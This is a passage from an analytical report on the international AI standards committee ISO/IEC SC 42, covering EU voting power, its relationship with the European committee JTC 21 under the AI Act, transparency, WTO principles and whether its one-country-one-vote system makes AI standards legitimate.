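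Western governments have adopted some of the same methods. The White House's 2024 plan for carrying out its standards strategy included incentives for taking part. The United States Studies Centre recommends that the US and Australian governments make standards work eligible for research tax credits. A credit for time spent on standards seems less likely to distort the work than a payment for each proposal.

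### Do EU countries vote as a bloc?

The EU has no vote in SC 42. The European Commission is a liaison organisation for the whole committee, and the European Parliament is one at working-group level. But each of the 27 member states can join and vote through its own National Body.

The latest membership count, from 2026, is 58 P-members and 25 O-members, according to *Standards Analysis ICT Sector* by ILNAS, Luxembourg's National Body. An older list of 41 P-members includes 16 EU countries, so if none of them has left, EU countries now hold at least 28% of the P-memberships.

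That would be enough to block a standard, which takes 15 negative votes if all 58 P-members vote and nobody else does. The other 11 EU countries could also vote on enquiry and final drafts. If all 27 voted no, a draft would fail unless at least 81 countries voted yes, 20 more than supported Office Open XML in 2008. The EU countries couldn't pass a standard by themselves, because it would need 39 votes in favour if all 58 P-members voted.

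However, there is little evidence that EU countries vote as a bloc. They split at the October 2024 plenary over the proposed standard on data from generative AI. Germany objected, two others abstained, and the rest neither objected nor abstained. A bloc would have voted together, although one resolution can't rule out coordination on other subjects.

Hennessy and Mügge also found less coordination among European National Bodies than outsiders might assume. They reviewed more than 50 documents and interviewed ten people off the record, mostly to study how the Commission influences standards bodies. In 2022 the Commission complained that member states, standards bodies and companies were not coordinating effectively in international work. Interviewees said the EU wanted to respect the independence of the system and avoid annoying participants from elsewhere. One thought it was deferring to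 the United States.

EU countries could still vote alike without organising a bloc. Luxembourg, for example, has a single national committee of 32 delegates for both SC 42 and JTC 21, the European AI committee. Where the same people handle both, a position they agreed in Europe can easily become their country's position in SC 42.

### How JTC 21 uses SC 42's work

EU countries have another reason not to fight every battle in SC 42: they can write a European standard instead. JTC 21 has 34 member countries, including some outside the EU, such as Norway and the United Kingdom. According to ILNAS, it has published 17 standards and has 34 projects under way. Its remit includes considering whether to adopt SC 42's standards, and it can use them in several ways:

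- **Adoption.** JTC 21 can take a finished international standard, with or without changes.
- **Joint development.** Two agreements between the European and international organisations, the Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements, allow both sides to approve one text at the same time. SC 42 planned joint ballots with JTC 21 for a series of specifications on AI and functional safety.
- **A European text.** JTC 21 can write its own standard, borrowing from international work where it is useful.

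JTC 21 sometimes uses both SC 42's work and a separate European project for the same subject. Its work on bias includes SC 42's specification on treating unwanted bias and a European project on managing it. In November 2025, about 20 of SC 42's standards and projects overlapped with JTC 21's programme and were marked as contributing to harmonised standards.

The best-known departure concerns ISO/IEC 42001. JTC 21's members considered its treatment of risk unsuitable for the AI Act. Another problem was that ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation and its processes, while the Act regulates products. A company with a well-run management system can still sell a product that breaks the law. JTC 21 is therefore preparing its own quality management standard, which builds on ISO/IEC 42001.

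The Commission has been unusually involved in this work. Independent consultants normally check whether a European standard meets the legal requirements, but the Commission is assessing the AI standards itself. Its officials have also followed JTC 21's discussions closely, and two participants told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had intervened when drafts conflicted with the Act.

In October 2025, the European standards organisations assigned a small drafting group to finish six badly delayed drafts before they went back to the working groups. National Bodies in Europe and the United States expressed concern, and the news service MLex reported that the decision had damaged trust in developing standards jointly with ISO and the IEC. The decision may well produce standards sooner. But the more the European texts come from a small group under pressure to meet the Act's deadlines, the harder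 it will be for SC 42 to use them as a basis for agreement with everyone else.

Hennessy and Mügge also credit the EU with influencing ideas, because an EU expert group promoted "trustworthy AI" and the term later became common in ISO's work. This argument is less convincing for SC 42, which had set up its trustworthiness group before the experts published their guidelines in April 2019. The EU probably helped to popularise an idea that the committee was already working on.

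### Smaller and developing countries

Developing countries make up about a third of SC 42's whole membership. If they make up the same share of its P-members, they have about 19 of the 58 votes, more than the 15 needed to block a standard. However, they are a very mixed group and would rarely have the same interests in AI.

Developing countries hold a much smaller share of the offices. South Africa is the only one besides China with one of the 19 posts, and it got its post through another ISO committee that shares a group with SC 42. Developing countries also have little say over who becomes chair, because JTC 1's P-members make that decision and a country can join SC 42 without joining JTC 1. JTC 1's May 2026 list of P-members included Brazil, India, Nigeria and South Africa, but not most of the smaller developing countries in SC 42, such as Rwanda and Uganda.

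Ireland leads two of SC 42's five working groups, which shows that a small country can have considerable influence if it supplies the right people. But Ireland is rich and has a large technology industry, so a poor country would find its example hard to copy.

India may be a better example. In 2024 it held 24 leadership posts in ISO, which ranked it only 15th, and no IEC secretariats, despite producing the third-largest number of scientific and engineering articles. It is more prominent in AI standards. Most of the proposed editors of the contested projects in October 2024 were Indian, and SC 42 held its next plenary in Delhi. India also has the secretariat of the JTC 1 subcommittee on software engineering, which works with SC 42 on testing AI systems.

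Voting takes little time or money compared with drafting, and delegates can attend even plenaries without travelling. About half of SC 42's roughly 250 attendees take part online. Drafting requires specialists who can spend years following a project, usually in English, and an employer willing to pay them. Even the EU has this problem, and in 2024 its own standards forum blamed a lack of funding for Europe's insufficient participation in international committees.

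SC 42 doesn't publish how many of its experts come from each country, so its membership figures show that more countries can vote, but not whether more of them are helping to write the standards. Membership and participation in drafting can differ widely. ISO's figures show that Iran added 149 committee memberships from 2017 to 2024, more than any major Western country, and the United States Studies Centre could not explain why.

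## Whether one country, one vote makes AI standards legitimate

A standard is legitimate if people who opposed it, or had no part in writing it, still have good reason to accept it. The argument that SC 42's voting system makes its standards legitimate has four premises:

1. Each National Body gathers the interests of its whole country.
2. Every country has an equal say.
3. The procedure is fair and open.
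4. The standards are voluntary and technical, so they neither force anyone to do anything nor settle questions that belong to elected governments.

The other premises need less support if the last one is true. A committee needs little democratic authority to recommend a way of measuring processing speed that everyone is free to ignore. It needs much more if companies have to follow the standard in practice, or if the standard determines how much bias is acceptable in a hiring tool.

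The evidence for the first premise is weak. Industry holds more than half the seats on the American, British, French and Dutch committees, and ISO doesn't audit how a country reaches its position.

Countries have an equal say in the ballots, but not in the work that comes before them. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 AI standards experts and heard that members from developing countries often abstain because they participate less in the work. One expert estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Equal votes still have some value because a large country has to persuade small ones.

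### What the public can see

SC 42's procedure is fair in several respects. The rules are public, the committee has to respond to every comment, and no country can pass a standard alone. Openness is a bigger problem, because members can see far more than the public can.

Members receive a compilation of all comments on a committee draft and, when the draft advances to the next stage, a record of what happened to each comment. The public doesn't see these documents or how each country voted in the ballots. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on who proposes standards or helps to draft them. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, only the committee manager may record a meeting, and only if nobody objects and the recording is used just to prepare the minutes or clarify what someone said. Some National Bodies, including Britain's BSI, let the public comment on enquiry drafts, but by that stage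 the drafters have settled most of the text.

One argument for keeping working meetings private is that experts may find it easier to change their minds or disagree with an employer when their remarks aren't published. That argument doesn't apply to ballots, because a country's vote is an official national position. Publishing it would let citizens see how their National Body voted on their behalf.

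Groups that want to see more can apply for liaison status, but the committee's national members decide whether to admit them. Hennessy and Mügge cite an EU forum's finding that some ISO and IEC committees had rejected the European Trade Union Confederation, the environmental group ECOS and Small Business Standards. SC 42, however, admitted the trade union confederation. The European process is more open to such groups but has drawn complaints about transparency, and the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into it in September 2025.

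Most finished standards are behind a paywall. ISO charges roughly 200 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001, a trivial amount for a company seeking certification. But a charity checking whether standards protect job applicants may need to buy several, because they refer to one another for definitions and methods. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) notes that ISO and the IEC earn income from these sales, so free access would require other funding.

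Paywalls are harder to defend when a law relies on the standard. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, describe a case in which the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards (C-588/21 P). ISO and the IEC responded with a legal challenge (case T-631/24). The ruling concerns harmonised standards, so it doesn't require free access to the rest of SC 42's catalogue.

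### The six WTO principles

ISO/IEC state that their procedures safeguard six principles for developing international standards. A World Trade Organization (WTO) committee agreed on these principles in 2000 (reprinted in WTO 2017). SC 42 has a mixed record on them.

| Principle | What it asks for | SC 42's record |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Easy access to information on current work, proposals and results, with time for written comments | The work programme is public, but countries' ballots are not, and most texts cost money |
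| Openness | Membership open to bodies from all WTO members without discrimination | Strong for countries |
| Impartiality and consensus | No favouring of particular suppliers, countries or regions | Equal votes, but large companies have an advantage in drafting |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Standards that meet regulatory and market needs | Some use by companies, but ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet the needs of the EU AI Act |
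| Coherence | No duplication of other international bodies' work | Many liaisons, but other bodies also write AI standards |
| Development dimension | No exclusion of developing countries in practice | Many members, but few offices and frequent abstentions |

The WTO doesn't certify standards bodies against this list. The archived US Commerce Department page *What are International Standards?* explains that the relevant trade agreement doesn't name the bodies whose standards count as international. The principles can still matter in a dispute. In a 2012 case about dolphin-safe tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body refused to recognise a group of countries as an international standards body because other countries could join only by invitation. SC 42 would easily pass that test.

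However, the openness principle is about access for countries, so SC 42 could satisfy it even if no consumer or trade union representatives took part.

### How voluntary standards gain force

A company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring an SC 42 standard, but trade rules, regulation, certification and procurement can make a standard difficult to avoid.

A voluntary international standard can limit what a government may require. Article 2.4 of the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base product rules on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A rule that follows such a standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although another country can try to rebut this. In 2002, Peru used Article 2.4 to defeat an EU rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one species,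 because an international food standard allowed the name for others.

This pressure is weaker for AI than the sardine case suggests. The exceptions are broad, and Roberts and Ziosi point out that countries diverge in practice. The agreement also covers goods but not services, so it is unclear how far it applies to an AI system that customers use over the internet.

The EU AI Act provides a more direct route. It sets broad requirements for high-risk systems and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. Once the European Commission cites a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to conform with the requirements the standard covers. Companies may use another method, but they must then show that it meets the requirements. According to Lewis and colleagues, providers can certify their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, with remote biometric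 identification as the exception. In those cases, the standard may be the main outside influence on how a company checks its product before selling it. SC 42's texts can acquire this status if JTC 21 adopts them and the Commission cites them.

An auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001 without any law requiring it, and a large customer can refuse to buy from suppliers without a certificate. Roberts and Ziosi expect this pressure to be less effective for AI than in some other industries, because AI companies sell to so many sectors that few customers have enough power to insist. Their interviewees also worried that a certificate for a language model might lose its value as soon as the developer updated the model.

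Governments can have a similar effect when they are the customer. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation, wants them to use standards in procurement instead of their own technical requirements. ICC's *AI governance and standards* (2025) argues that this would help guide smaller companies, which often don't take part in standards work or know about it. Doing so may well spread good practice, but it would also impose requirements on companies that had no say in them.

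So far, SC 42's standards have had limited practical effect. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that few companies adopt international AI standards, though ISO/IEC 42001 is a partial exception. If regulators and large customers start to rely on these standards, the claim that they are voluntary will become less convincing.

### Do governments keep control?

One reply is that governments remain in charge because they choose which standards to cite. The EU is good evidence for this. The Commission assesses harmonised standards before citing them, and member states and the European Parliament can object. If the standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". Europe also rejected ISO/IEC 42001's approach to risk, which shows that SC 42's approval doesn't guarantee acceptance.

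But choosing between finished texts gives a government less control than writing them. Hennessy and Mügge explain that once the European standards organisations accept a request, the Commission formally has no power over the content, though its officials have intervened in practice. Rejecting a late standard may leave companies with nothing to follow, which puts pressure on the Commission to accept a flawed text. Many smaller governments also lack the staff to examine standards closely, and no government makes a decision when a private customer demands certification.

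Even where the reply succeeds, it gives little support to the claim that one country, one vote makes a standard legitimate, because the legitimacy then comes from the government that cites the standard. Voters in Germany can hold politicians responsible for citing it whether 58 countries wrote the text or only five.

### Is fairness a technical question?

Roberts and Ziosi chose fairness in large language models as their case study. They interviewed people who write standards, people in competing organisations, and people in government and business who use standards. They looked for a wide range of views, not a representative sample, so the interviews are better evidence of what the problems are than of how common they are. They identified four:

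- **Adoption:** companies have little incentive to use the standards, and many feel overwhelmed by competing guidance from industry groups and governments.
- **Values:** standards bodies have little experience of settling ethical disagreements, and countries have different values and equality laws.
- **Participation:** civil society, small companies and developing countries are underrepresented. One interviewee contrasted people paid by big technology companies to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five.
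- **Speed:** an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months, while developers update their models frequently.

Addressing one of the last two problems can make the other worse. Some interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work because newcomers reopened questions on which the group had nearly agreed. A more legitimate process may therefore produce an outdated standard.

Value judgments pose the most serious problem for the claim that standards are technical. The four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, treats a selection process as potentially discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. A hiring tool that selects 50% of men and 40% of women just passes. Measuring those rates doesn't settle whether the gap of ten percentage points is fair. One interviewee said that using a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the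 United Kingdom.

SC 42 can avoid some of these questions. Its technical report on bias, ISO/IEC TR 24027, treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and doesn't directly address fairness. A standard could also require companies to report selection rates without setting an acceptable gap. According to Lewis and colleagues, SC 42 confines ethics and fundamental rights to technical reports, which can't contain requirements. But ethical choices can enter a standard without being labelled as ethical, as happened with ISO/IEC 42001's approach to risk.

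ISO, the IEC and the ITU no longer present AI standards as purely technical. In their Seoul Statement, they committed to including "socio-technical dimensions" and to better understanding how standards affect human rights (ISO, *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit*, 2025). This may improve the standards, but it also weakens the argument that they need little democratic authority because they are technical.

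Roberts and Ziosi propose that bodies such as ISO concentrate on established, "trailing-edge" issues, mainly through management and process standards, while faster organisations write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" issues, such as how to test the newest models. For example, a standard could require a company to evaluate its model for bias, and the industry consortium MLCommons could supply the test.

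This would use the strengths of both kinds of organisation, and it is probably the most practical way to address the problem of speed. It helps less with values, because whoever designs the test has to choose which groups to compare and which differences count as bias, and an industry consortium has a weaker claim to make those choices than SC 42 does.

### Other ways to write AI standards

The ITU is a United Nations agency with 194 member states, so governments take part directly. In a democracy, a minister can answer to parliament for what the country does there. But many of the ITU's members aren't democracies. Fort reports that several important participants, including some major US companies, have dropped out because of the ITU's weak procedures and politically motivated proposals. The ITU's AI standards have also concentrated on telecommunication networks and barely address fairness.

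At the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), people and organisations can participate without going through a National Body. This helps experts whose national committee is inactive or dominated by others. The IEEE has published a standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003. But Fort describes its participants as disproportionately American, and open membership still favours those who have the time to take part.

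Companies have their own votes in the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, and in 2022 the European Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes there than the organisations representing all stakeholders. The EU then changed the law so that only representatives of national standards bodies can make decisions on the standards it requests. National committees are also open to corporate influence, but EU lawmakers evidently considered them the better safeguard.

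AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks, could also take a larger role. Fort rated three possible coalitions on their legitimacy, expertise and ability to respond quickly to change.

| Coalition | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes from the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (ten countries and the EU) | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
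| The United States and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All of SC 42's members, with the institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Terminology and compatibility between systems |

These ratings are Fort's own judgements. The low score for SC 42's expertise seems harsh, because Fort bases it on the general nature of the National Bodies and gives little credit to the specialists they send. The high score for legitimacy rests largely on ISO's reputation and the number of countries involved, so it can't show whether these are enough to make a standard legitimate.

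SC 42 has grown from 39 P-members to 58 since Fort's comparison, which adds to its advantage in breadth. In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute and China launched a counterpart to the safety institutes. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The United States and China would therefore more easily identify who should negotiate. But Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' links with SC 42 appeared weak. The institutes have mostly produced tests and guidance, not formal standards.

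Standards from the smaller coalitions might also not count as international under trade law, because the groups are closed. Fort suggests the Seoul signatories could submit their work to SC 42 afterwards. That could save time, but most countries would then be reacting to a text that a few rich ones had already agreed on.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a different approach to what it calls the "democratic deficit" of industry standards. Governments would set the required outcomes, such as a limit on discrimination in hiring, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators. This would leave the choice of values to governments and the technical methods to private regulators. Regulators could compete for customers by being lenient, so the proposal depends on governments auditing them well. Clark works at Anthropic,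 an AI company that such a system would presumably regulate.

### What if votes had different weights?

India has about 2,000 times as many people as Luxembourg, but each country has one vote. One alternative is to weight votes by population. Another is to weight them by investment in AI, on the grounds that the countries building the technology know most about it and have to make the standards work. Investment is hard to compare across countries, particularly where the state provides much of the money, so the table uses Hennessy and Mügge's counts of large AI models developed in each place, for autumn 2025, as a rough substitute.

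| Basis for votes | United States | China | India | EU countries combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for each of the 58 P-members | 2% | 2% | 2% | At least 28% |
| Population, if every country voted | 4% | 17% | 18% | 5% |
| Large AI models | More than 50% | About 25% | Not given | About 4% |

Weighting votes by population would benefit India and China most. Together they would have about 35% of the votes, enough to block any standard under the current thresholds. European countries would lose the most, and even with the United States they could no longer block a draft.

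Weighting votes by population would not give people the equal say that makes the idea attractive, because National Bodies don't consult people equally. The US vote would count on behalf of more than 340 million people, but its AI committee listed only 42 participants, most of them companies. Giving a country more votes would magnify any bias in how it forms its position.

Weighting votes by AI models would let the United States block any standard alone, and the United States and China could probably pass anything they agreed on. Weighting votes by investment might favour the United States even more. Supporters could reasonably argue that a standard has little effect if the leading developers ignore it. But many AI standards are meant to protect people from what developers do, and countries that mainly import AI would have almost no influence over them. Such weighting would also be hard to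 reconcile with the WTO principle against favouring particular countries or suppliers.

One compromise would require approval from a majority of countries that also represents a majority of the population. CEN and CENELEC, the European organisations that run JTC 21, already give larger countries more weight in formal votes. Requiring both majorities in SC 42 would answer some objections to equal votes and to population weighting, but it would make standards easier to block, and companies would still do much of the drafting.
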